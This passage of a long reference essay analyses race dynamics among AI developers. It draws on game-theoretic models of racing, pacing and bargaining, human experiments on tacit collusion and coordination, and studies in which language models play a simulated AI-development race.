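This is only a weak reason to be wary of modest improvements in monitoring. The reversal happens only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. At 50% trust, a firm is willing to stop first at every lag in the table. Even with slow detection, the distrustful firms might not stop, because racing forever is also an equilibrium for them.

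### An entrant that will never stop

An entrant can fill the role of the crazy type without being irrational. A state-backed company might put national prestige ahead of profit, or a start-up might believe the danger is imaginary. The reason makes no difference to the incumbents if the entrant will never stop.

As a rough extension of the example, suppose two incumbents trust each other completely and can act as one firm, and a newcomer draws level with them. Their choice now depends on how much they trust the newcomer to stop. If they are certain it never will, stopping is worth 0.74 to them and racing is worth 1.18, so they race, even though they would have held back without the newcomer.

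If the incumbents think a newcomer at the frontier is likely enough to refuse to stop, they will race against it even if it would have stopped if they had. New companies are especially hard to judge because a start-up with no product on the market reveals little about its progress or intentions.

The comparison fails if the entrant is far behind. Both firms in *Racing to Ruin* start at the same level, so a crazy rival keeps the frontier moving from the moment the other firm stops. A distant newcomer first repeats development that the incumbents have already completed safely, so it adds no new danger until it passes them. In the example, if the newcomer is more than about eight months behind, incumbents do better by stopping than by racing, even if they know it will never stop, because the safe months are worth more to them than the lead they give up. If they could also resume development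 later, waiting would be at least as attractive.

A distant entrant may also behave more cautiously than a crazy type. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not deploy the technology unless it catches up. The entrants most like the crazy type are therefore those close to the frontier and determined not to let the incumbents win.

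A company that advances mainly by distillation can keep copying after the incumbents stop, but it will struggle to surpass them without research of its own. It might take customers from incumbents that stopped, but it would be less likely to develop dangerous new capabilities.

On the other hand, a close follower could be worse than the model implies. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the leading firm's technology affects the danger. If a firm just behind the frontier also added to the danger, a firm that stopped would make the race safer for its rivals. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that this might encourage those rivals to race for longer.

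### A rival's strength and a rival's restraint

Fudenberg and Koh's results mostly support transparency, but in Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, the race was more dangerous when capabilities were public than when each team knew only its own.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this result depends on how reliably the stronger competitor wins. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues study two states and leave some room for luck. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

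1/(1 + e^(−md)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning if m is 6, and more than 99% if m is 50. The original model is the limit as m grows without bound.

When capabilities become public, two states that are far apart become more careful because they learn that cutting corners would change little, while two that are close become more reckless because they learn that a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race. The added recklessness outweighs the added care only in decisive races. In the main simulation, public information is more dangerous than private information if m is above about 6, and safer below that. States that do not know even their own capability can be less reckless than states that know only their own, and are never more so.

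If the loser's technology can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, each state bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, and both take fewer precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate how secrecy can speed up a race. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the satellite Sputnik to illustrate how seeing a rival's progress can also speed up a race. Its launch by the Soviet Union in 1957 showed the Americans how close the race was and pushed them to move faster.

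These cases show that both reactions are possible, but they are weak evidence for the model. Each combination of secrecy and distance has only one case, and a missile buildup is not the same as neglecting safety.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different information. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. study competitors that learn how strong a rival is before making a single choice about safety. Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can see whether a rival is holding back and can change course in response. Emery-Xu et al. note that information may play a different role where agreements are possible, because states can then make their conduct depend on what others do.

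| Model | What a firm or state learns about its rival | Effect of more or faster information |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Its capability | More danger in the two-team example |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Its capability, where luck also affects who wins | More danger in very decisive races, less in others |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Its progress, and so whether it is pacing | Pacing survives at more levels of danger |
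| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Whether it has stopped | Usually less racing, but possibly more if trust is low |

Learning that a rival is close behind makes a leader cut corners on safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but can lead it to wait in the pacing model.

AI developers could therefore benefit from disclosing their restraint but not their progress. A benchmark score for an unreleased model mainly shows how close the race is. An inspector can confirm that a company has not started a larger training run without publishing any score. Restraint and progress are hard to separate completely, since anyone who sees a developer's capabilities month after month can also work out how fast it is moving.

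## Theory: bargaining over terms between unequal rivals

Two developers may both want to slow down and still fail to do so because they cannot agree on how much, for how long or who should stop first. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) argues that states that want to cooperate must first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, and then enforce the one they chose. The repeated prisoner's dilemma describes only the enforcement stage. Fearon wrote about arms control and trade, but rival companies face the same two stages.

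### Dividing the gain from slowing down

A bargaining problem consists of the deals two parties could make and the disagreement point, which is what each gets if they make no deal. The best-known solution is the Nash bargaining solution, which *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines as the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

Suppose a leader expects profits worth 50 from an unrestrained race, and a follower expects 20. Slowing down together would make a disaster less likely and raise their total from 70 to 100. If they can divide the 100 however they like, the product of their gains is largest when the gains are equal. Each gains 15, so the leader gets 65 and the follower 35. In general, the leader gets

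½(S + l − f),

where S is the total under the deal, and l and f are what the leader and the follower would get without one. The leader gets more because it has the better fallback. If a new contract raised its fallback to 60, the split would become 70 and 30.

The Nash solution follows from four assumptions. The parties leave no gains unused, equal parties get equal shares, the units of measurement don't matter, and ruling out a deal that nobody would have chosen changes nothing. The last assumption is the most disputed, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution drops it. If no possible deal could give the leader more than 70, the Nash solution is still 65 for the leader and 35 for the follower. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the gains in proportion to the most each party could gain, which is 20 for the leader and 30 for the follower, so the leader gets 62 and the follower 38.

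Under either rule, a developer with a better fallback gets better terms, so the prospect of talks can speed up a race. Suppose each developer can spend 4 on faster training that raises its own fallback by 5 and lowers its rival's by 5. If only one does so, it gains 5 in the bargaining under the Nash formula, or 1 after subtracting what it spent. If both do, the effects cancel out and each ends up 4 worse off.

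### A freeze or a common ceiling

Rival companies cannot easily divide the gain by paying each other, partly because of competition law. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The companies therefore have to divide the gain mostly through the rules of the slowdown.

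A freeze at current positions favors the leader, while a common ceiling lets the follower catch up. Suppose the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model is one year of full-speed work ahead, with the same numbers as before. Under a freeze, the leader earns profit at a rate of 1.22 and the follower at 0.90. Under a ceiling at the leader's current level, both earn 1.11 once the follower reaches it, which is about 10% less than under the freeze for the leader and 22% more for the follower. Both rules stop the frontier at the same place, so each developer can defend its preferred rule on safety grounds.

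A freeze changes rivals' bargaining positions even though it preserves the gap in capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from the leader's ideas and it has fewer of them left to learn as the gap closes. During a joint freeze, however, both countries keep adding computing power. After two years of honest compliance, a follower that broke the freeze would need only 5.74 months to catch up.

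The leader then has less time to discover a violation and respond, so the countries need more monitoring. In Gan's example, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating initially uses up 57% of what each country gains from cooperating. This share reaches 100% after 18.9 months, after which the countries cannot sustain the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months. Gan assumed the payoffs and took the speed of development from a scenario, so these dates are only illustrations. But the need for monitoring would also grow under any other freeze that lets chips accumulate.

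### Holding out for better terms

In Fearon's model, two parties can choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each can hold out in the hope that the other will concede, and both bear the cost of having no agreement in the meantime. If they don't settle at once, the average delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Here the parties share a benefit of 1 per year, and a party's share is x under its better deal and y under its worse one. The yearly costs of having no deal are c₁ and c₂, and r is the discount rate. If the winner of the standoff takes the whole benefit and each party's cost is 5 per year, the average delay is about ten weeks at a discount rate of 50% a year, one year at 10%, and five years at 2%.

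Patience therefore makes a deal easier to enforce, as in the models of price restraint, but harder to reach, because patient parties place more value on good terms that will last and mind delay less. A party may also hold out to prove that it can manage without a deal, since its rival would not believe it if it simply said so.

The stronger party can also bargain too well. A party that receives a share s of the benefit will keep the deal only if

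r × L ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − s)],

where L is the detection lag and a is what it earns per year by cheating unnoticed. With a at 2, c at 1 and a discount rate of 30%, an even split survives a lag of up to 2.3 years. A split of 90% to 10% survives only 1.5 years, because the party with 10% has less to lose. A follower that would suffer badly without a deal tolerates worse terms. If its cost of having no deal is 2, it will keep even the lopsided deal with a lag of up to 2.5 years.

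Fearon found this kind of standoff in trade and arms talks. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' legal authority expired. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the US should not give up its bargaining power for little in return, because the Soviet economy could not keep up the arms race indefinitely.

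These cases don't show that bargaining is generally a bigger obstacle than enforcement. Fearon points out that governments seldom negotiate seriously over deals they expect to be unenforceable, so such deals rarely appear in the record. The model also allows only two deals. When parties can propose any compromise, it is unclear in theory whether patience causes delay.

If the model is right, AI developers would find a one-year pact easier to agree on than a permanent one, because bad terms would not bind them for long. But they would have less to lose by cheating near the end of the year, unless they expected to renew the pact.

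### When a rival is growing stronger

Two parties that agree on fair terms today may disagree once their strengths change, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Fearon (1995) named it as one of three reasons why states fight costly wars when a settlement would leave both better off, along with private information and stakes that the parties cannot divide. Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, and that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war.

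A similar problem arises in Wiseman's price-war model, where a weak firm cannot credibly promise to share profits after it becomes strong. An example loosely based on Powell's argument shows how fast a shift in power must be to prevent a deal. Two developers can share profits of 1 a year, which are worth 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. An all-out contest would destroy 20% of this and give the winner the remaining 8. The leader has a 70% chance of winning, so a contest is worth 5.6 to it.

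The follower could offer the leader the whole of this year's profit. But if it expects to be stronger next year, it cannot credibly promise more for later years than the leader could then get by fighting. If the leader's chance of winning will fall to p and stay there, the best credible offer is worth

1 + 0.9 × 8p.

This is less than 5.6 if p is below about 64%. A fall of just over six percentage points in one year is therefore enough to make the leader fight now. A binding promise of 56% of all future profits would satisfy the leader and also leave the follower better off than fighting would.

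Positions in AI can shift at least this quickly. The Indian Express' *How Anthropic leapfrogged arch rival OpenAI to a near-$1 trillion valuation* describes how Anthropic overtook OpenAI, which its founders had left about five years earlier. Valuation is only a rough guide to strength, but it affects how much computing power a developer can afford. The leader may also be the one growing stronger, for example if its models speed up its own research. In that case, the follower has reason to doubt that the leader will keep to the deal.

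### What developers could trade or pledge

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all affiliated with OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five conditions that favor cooperation:

- Each developer trusts the others to cooperate.
- Mutual cooperation brings large gains.
- A developer loses little if it cooperates and its rival does not.
- A developer gains little by exploiting a rival's cooperation.
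- Mutual defection is costly.

In the earlier assurance game, holding back required 62.5% trust. Changing any one of a developer's four payoffs by 2 in the direction that favors holding back lowers this to 50%. Developers that cannot build trust can therefore change the payoffs so that they need less of it. Askell and colleagues add that close competition makes cooperation harder, because a developer gains more by exploiting a rival that is only slightly ahead or behind.

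Waiting periods, which featured in the 2026 debate about pacing, are one possible concession. Their effect on a developer's lead depends on who has to wait. If two developers six months apart each wait three months before every release, the gap stays the same. If only the developer at the frontier must wait, its lead shrinks to three months. Rivals can easily check a delay before release, but not a delay before a developer uses a model internally.

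Developers could also give outside evaluators, or each other, access to their models. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that the two companies were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models without keeping the data. Such an agreement would be a modest concession, since customers can already use those models. Access to unreleased systems would reveal more about whether a rival was holding back, but it would also expose more of the rival's secrets. The Soviet Union refused on-site arms inspections for a similar reason, and Fearon recounts that Khrushchev compared an American inspector to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese.

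A developer gives up less by sharing safety research, because it also benefits if its rival avoids a disaster. In Gan's model of two countries, a verified promise to match each other's safety research extends the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months. But safety research is a poor substitute for slowing down in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). With three labs racing and an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe, raising the share of computing power each lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers that chance to 54%, while a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4%. If only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partway, so it gets little in return for going first.

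Broader cooperation may even be harmful because, as Kapelko (2026) points out in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, labs that pool data and computing power speed up the development of dangerous systems. Kapelko proposes an intermediary that would arrange such deals and charge a fee to fund safety research. Without an intermediary, labs must find resources that complement each other, settle who owns the results, and check compliance, without revealing secrets before they sign.

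A pledge to share future profits makes winning less important. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the winner of the race received 22 and the loser 2, and a developer gained 5 by accelerating alone but lost 3 to the shared danger. If the winner gave 5 to the loser, the prizes would be 17 and 7. A developer would then gain only 2.5 by accelerating alone, less than the 3 it would lose, so it would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. Making the winner pay is difficult, especially if its technology has made it too powerful for a court to control.

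The most drastic pledge is to leave the race. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Askell and colleagues cite this clause as a way for close competitors to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. If the leading developer believed this pledge, it would have less reason to cut corners. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and did not name anyone else to judge whether a project qualified.

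The parties would also have to agree on what the joint system should do. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) notes that two nations that cannot agree on this may prefer to build separate systems, which could start an arms race.

OpenAI's newer principles, set out in April in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), do not include the promise (Euronews, 2026). Altman instead expects OpenAI to collaborate at times with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He did not say there whether the principles replaced the charter, but he wrote that OpenAI had become "a much larger force in the world" and would be open about changes to its principles. Whatever the reason for the omission, a rival could not safely rely on a promise that OpenAI was free to revise as it grew.

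Outside enforcement can make pledges more reliable. Askell and colleagues compare two US industry programs, one for nuclear power and one for chemicals, and suggest that the nuclear program may have worked better because a government regulator could monitor it and impose penalties.

### Deals that do not bind a newcomer

A possible entrant makes any deal among the incumbents less valuable. In the Nash example, slowing down was worth 30 in total, or 15 to each developer. If there is an even chance that a newcomer will reach the frontier and eliminate this gain, the deal is worth only 7.5 to each. If monitoring the deal costs each of them 10, they will no longer sign it.

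*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. It estimates that an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

A newcomer may prefer to stay out of an agreement and benefit from the others' restraint. In the three-firm market from Vasconcelos's model, each firm earns 12 if all hold back and 9 if all compete. If only two hold back, they earn 8 each and the outsider earns 16. Because the two would earn more by competing than by holding back alone, they can credibly refuse to hold back unless the third firm joins. This threat is weaker if the incumbents have already committed to holding back, or if they want to slow down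 for their own safety whatever the newcomer does.

Incumbents could attract outsiders with benefits, such as the access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses in the 2025 proposal. But if the offer stays open, a newcomer may wait until it is stronger and can demand more. In the Nash example, a follower that raised its fallback from 20 to 30 before signing would get 40 instead of 35. The incumbents could instead make the deal take effect only once every developer near the frontier had signed. No developer could then stay out and benefit from the others' restraint, but the last one to sign could hold out for better terms.

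## Experiments with people and with language models

In theory, both restraint and racing are often possible outcomes, so economists have had people play small versions of these games for real money to see which occurs. To imitate a game with no known end, they decide at random after each round whether to play another. The probability of another round then serves as the discount factor.

### From two firms to four

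Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, studied markets with two to five firms. Each participant ran a firm and chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Pairs restricted their output more than groups of four, and more of the two-firm markets looked like cartels. The title has become shorthand for the rule of thumb that more than three firms are unlikely to restrict output without communicating.

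Later experiments are mostly consistent with this. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, compared markets of two, four and six firms that could not talk, and found less restraint in each larger market. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth gave firms more practice by having the same ones play together for 1,200 periods. Pairs slowly learned to limit their output, but none of the four-firm markets did so permanently. Average output in the four-firm markets stayed above even the level that theory predicts for firms that compete without considering the future.

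Most participants in such experiments are students. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes an experiment by Waichman and colleagues that also recruited managers. When participants could not communicate, pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not statistically significant among managers. Managers may behave differently from students, or there may have been too few of them to detect a difference between pairs and groups of three.

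Frontier AI, with three leading companies and several close followers, is near the size at which unspoken restraint broke down in these markets.

### What talking adds

In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) measured how much more firms refrain from undercutting each other when they can talk. They recruited 168 students at the University of Exeter and put them in markets of two, four, six or eight firms. In each period, every firm named a whole-number price from 0 to 100. Firms had no production costs. The firm with the lowest price sold to all 300 simulated customers, firms that tied for lowest split the sales, and the others earned nothing. After 20 periods, each further period had a 5/6 chance of being followed by another.

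The students first played 29 periods in silence, then 24 more in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting each price. The messages were not binding. The table shows the average price at which customers bought, leaving out the first five periods, and the critical discount factor for each number of firms.

| Firms | Critical discount factor | Price without talk | Price with talk | Gain from talk |
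|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 |

In theory, the chance of another period, about 0.83, was high enough for four firms to sustain a price of 100, but without talk their prices were far below that. With eight firms the chance was too low to sustain that price, yet talk still brought the average price to 55, although the price declined over time. The critical discount factor therefore predicted people's prices poorly, whether or not they could talk.

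Groups of four firms gained the most from talking. Groups of two did fairly well without it, and groups of eight struggled even when they could exchange messages. If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, middle-sized groups have the strongest reason to replace tacit coordination with an explicit agreement.

The arrangements were hard to repair even when participants could talk. Once the price had fallen below 99, pairs returned it to 100 in the next period 19% of the time, and groups of eight did so only 1% of the time.

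Groups could, however, keep prices high after they stopped talking. Six other groups of four could exchange messages in the first part of the experiment but not in the second. Their average price was 89 while they could talk and 67 afterwards, compared with 6 for groups of four that had not yet talked. Experience alone does not explain the difference, because prices in groups that never talked stayed at about 3 in the first part and 6 in the second. By analogy, AI developers that met to discuss safety might find it easier to hold back later without meeting, and they could also begin to hold back from competing on price.

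The kind of information rivals exchange also affects how well they coordinate. Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020) let firms exchange either "hard" information, meaning verifiable records of past conduct, or "soft" information, meaning unverifiable statements about what they would do next. Soft information raised prices substantially, while hard information raised them only slightly. Statements of intent may therefore help rivals coordinate more than audits do. But rivals can usually see a firm's past conduct in the market before long, whereas an AI developer can hide a training run for months, so verified records may be more useful to AI developers than to the firms in this experiment.

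In *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion*, firms that faced sanctions were less likely to discuss price fixing explicitly, and prices were lower when their discussions were vaguer.

Fonseca and Normann warn against taking their numbers literally. The students earned about £14 for an hour's work, sold identical products, and could see every rival's price after each period. Restraint could collapse at a different point under different rules. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that more firms weaken restraint and that talk strengthens it than it gives for the size of either effect.

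### When repeated dilemmas produce cooperation

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found that people cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but that this alone is not enough to make most people cooperate. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, they found that when cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, people cooperate to some extent at first and then learn not to.

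A better guide is how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this reference, two developers earn 12 each if both hold back and 9 each if both race. A developer that races alone earns 14 and leaves its rival with 4. Suppose each developer either always races or follows a trigger strategy with permanent retaliation. If the rival always races, a developer that holds back in the first round earns 5 less than if it had raced, 4 instead of 9. If the rival also holds back, the gain depends on how long the game is likely to last.

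| Chance of another round | Gain if the rival holds back too | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | None | Holding back never pays |
| 0.50 | 1 | 83% |
| 0.75 | 7 | 42% |
| 0.90 | 25 | 17% |

At 0.50, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but a player needs to be 83% sure that the other will show restraint before trying it. Many people don't trust a stranger that much, and those who try restraint and are exploited will trust less the next time. At 0.90, even a fairly suspicious player has reason to try restraint.

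This also suggests why four firms that could not exchange messages failed to keep their prices at 100, even though theory allowed it. A firm that kept its price at 100 needed all three rivals to do the same, and without messages it had little reason to expect that. Messages did not change the payoffs, but they gave each firm more reason to expect its rivals to keep their prices at 100.

### Newcomers who know the group's history

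Every firm in those markets was there from the start. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* studied groups that newcomers joined one or a few at a time.

Weber's game has the same weakest-link structure as protection against copying. Each player chooses an effort level from 1 to 7. Players earn 20 cents, plus 20 cents for each level of the lowest choice in the group, minus 10 cents for each level of their own choice. Each player earns 90 cents if everyone chooses 7, but only 30 cents if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 loses 30 cents.

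Every level is a Nash equilibrium, and everyone prefers 7. But group size strongly affects how people play. Weber collected earlier results from the fifth period of play.

| Players | Groups | Everyone chose 7 | Somebody chose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

If the only choices were 7 and 1, a player should choose 7 when there is at least an even chance that everyone else will. That means 50% confidence in a single partner, or about 94% confidence in each of 11 others who choose independently.

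Weber ran sessions with groups of 12 students at American universities. In five sessions, all 12 played from the first period. In the others, two people began and the rest joined at times announced in advance, so that all 12 were playing in the last few of the 22 periods. In some of these groups, newcomers saw the lowest choice from every earlier period, and everyone knew they had seen it. In other groups, newcomers waited in a separate room until they joined and were told nothing about earlier choices.

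No group that started with 12 players kept its lowest choice above 1, and no slow-growing group did so if its newcomers didn't know its history. Several groups with informed newcomers did better, and some kept everyone at 7. But coordination eventually collapsed in many of the groups with informed newcomers.

According to Weber, an uninformed newcomer makes everyone less certain, including the incumbents, who now have to guess what the newcomer expects them to do. A visible record of past behavior reduces this uncertainty. AI developers that want a newcomer to adopt their safety practices might therefore publish how well they have followed them, and might find it easier to admit newcomers one at a time than to start with a large group.

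The comparison works only if the newcomer wants what the group wants. Weber's newcomers earned the most by matching the others. A firm that enters a market where prices are high can earn more by undercutting the incumbents, and knowing their history of restraint would only show it how much it could gain. Neither Weber's experiment nor the market experiments above put a newcomer into a market where the others were already colluding. The groups of four that kept prices high after losing their messages come closest, but all four members had taken part in the conversation, which a newcomer would have missed.

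### An experimental AI race

Domingos and Han designed the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* to resemble AI development more closely. Two participants play rival companies and choose safe or unsafe development each round. Their choices give the following payoffs, with Company 1's first.

| | Company 2 plays safe | Company 2 plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
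| **Company 1 plays safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Company 1 plays unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Safe development moves a company forward by 1 step per round and unsafe development by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, after which each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so it averages nine rounds. The company ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, which the two split if they tie. The prize is worth far more than all the round payoffs together, so a lead of half a step at the end is decisive.

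Only a company that wins or ties risks a setback, which would wipe out everything it has earned, including the prize. A company that played unsafe in every round faces the maximum risk, which is 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. One that played unsafe in half the rounds faces half that risk. The loser keeps its round payoffs however often it played unsafe.

If companies can only play safe or unsafe throughout, a company facing a safe rival expects 59 if it also plays safe. If it plays unsafe, it wins for certain and expects 121.6 times its chance of avoiding a setback. Both playing safe is therefore an equilibrium if the maximum risk is above 51.5%. Against an unsafe rival, a safe company always loses and expects 5.4, while an unsafe one expects 68 times its chance of avoiding a setback. Both playing unsafe is therefore an equilibrium unless the maximum risk is above 92.1%.

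| Maximum risk | Equilibria | Version of the game in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 51.5% | Both play unsafe | 10% |
| 51.5% to 92.1% | Both play safe, or both play unsafe | 60% and 90% |
| Above 92.1% | Both play safe | None |

These three ranges resemble those in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model.

When companies can react to each other, always playing safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can play unsafe once, play safe from then on, and win by half a step at little risk. Domingos and Han also considered two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. Of these and the two fixed strategies, always safe and always unsafe, starting safe and then copying is the only equilibrium at a maximum risk of 90%. Against a company that always plays unsafe, the copier finishes half a step behind, so it loses the prize but avoids the setback.

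Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paid each participant £2 plus a bonus of up to £5, and the prize of 100 was worth £2. From the second round on, participants played unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 56% when it was 60%, and 56% when it was 90%. Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play safer at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. Participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they raced either.

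The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. After a rival chose unsafe, the odds that a participant would play unsafe in the next round more than doubled. Part of this association may reflect that some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. The type of regression that Domingos and Han had planned in advance allows for such differences. Its estimate was less than half as large as the one from their most detailed later analysis, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

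The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of playing unsafe next by about a quarter, so those who trailed took more risks. But this result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis excluded first-round choices. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the pattern was, if anything, the reverse. Domingos and Han looked for these effects only after their original predictions had failed, so confirming them requires a new experiment.

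The experiment suggests that people in a race pay attention to their rival's conduct and may respond to recklessness by being reckless themselves. It cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition, because every participant had a rival. It is an even weaker guide to how often an executive would cut corners with billions at stake, because an executive has months to decide, answers to a board and lawyers, and can often call the rival. The setback in the game also hurt only the winner, whereas the disasters in the earlier models ruin every firm. Executives might take more care than people playing for £2, or less care if they stood to gain a fortune and others would bear most of the harm.

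### Language models in the same race

In August, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Each model played against copies of itself. Most were small and cheap, but the group also included Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The models also reacted differently to the level of risk. The figures below for people leave out the first round, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

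| Player | Unsafe at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 showed the clearest pattern, and people's choices were less regular. The model played unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, and its overall unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also played safe at 60% risk. This matches a strategy of playing safe whenever mutual safety can be an equilibrium in the simple version of the game.

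People and models differ much more than their averages show. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but the rival's last move was the best predictor of people's choices and hardly helped to predict the model's. Pham and colleagues found 11 typical sequences of moves, which covered 87% of the individual records of people and models together. People produced all 11, while GPT-5-nano followed one of just three, all mostly safe, in 95% of its races. A simulation in which one model plays every company would therefore miss the variety of temperaments that makes real rivals hard to predict.

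Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using the two GPT models. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies. But the payoffs also changed with the number of companies. If all play safe, each earns 0.33 per round with three companies and loses 0.20 with five. The races therefore cannot isolate the effect of an additional competitor or test the theories that disagree about it.

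In these larger races, GPT-5-nano seemed to take more risks when it was behind, as people are thought to. It played unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was last. When its instructions described its company's executive as a risk-taker, the order reversed, and it played unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. This is probably because unsafe play is faster, so the most reckless companies end up in front. The same problem makes it hard to measure how falling behind affects people, since their positions aren't assigned at random.

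The instructions affected the models' play more than anything in the game did. Telling a model that its executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured willingness to take risks made almost no difference. A researcher can largely determine how a simulated company behaves by writing such a description, so the result is little evidence of how a real company would behave.

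A model can also make sensible-looking moves without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs 17% of the time. Presenting the same game with a different story changed its rate of unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points. Stronger models probably keep track better, but Pham and colleagues did not run this test on the seven models they compared with people.

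A wider test points to similar differences between models. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 written scenarios, most generated from a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defense minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment while a rival makes the same choice. Across all the scenarios, the models failed 39% of the time to choose the action that was best for everyone.

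| Model | Best joint action in prisoner's dilemmas | In assurance games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% |

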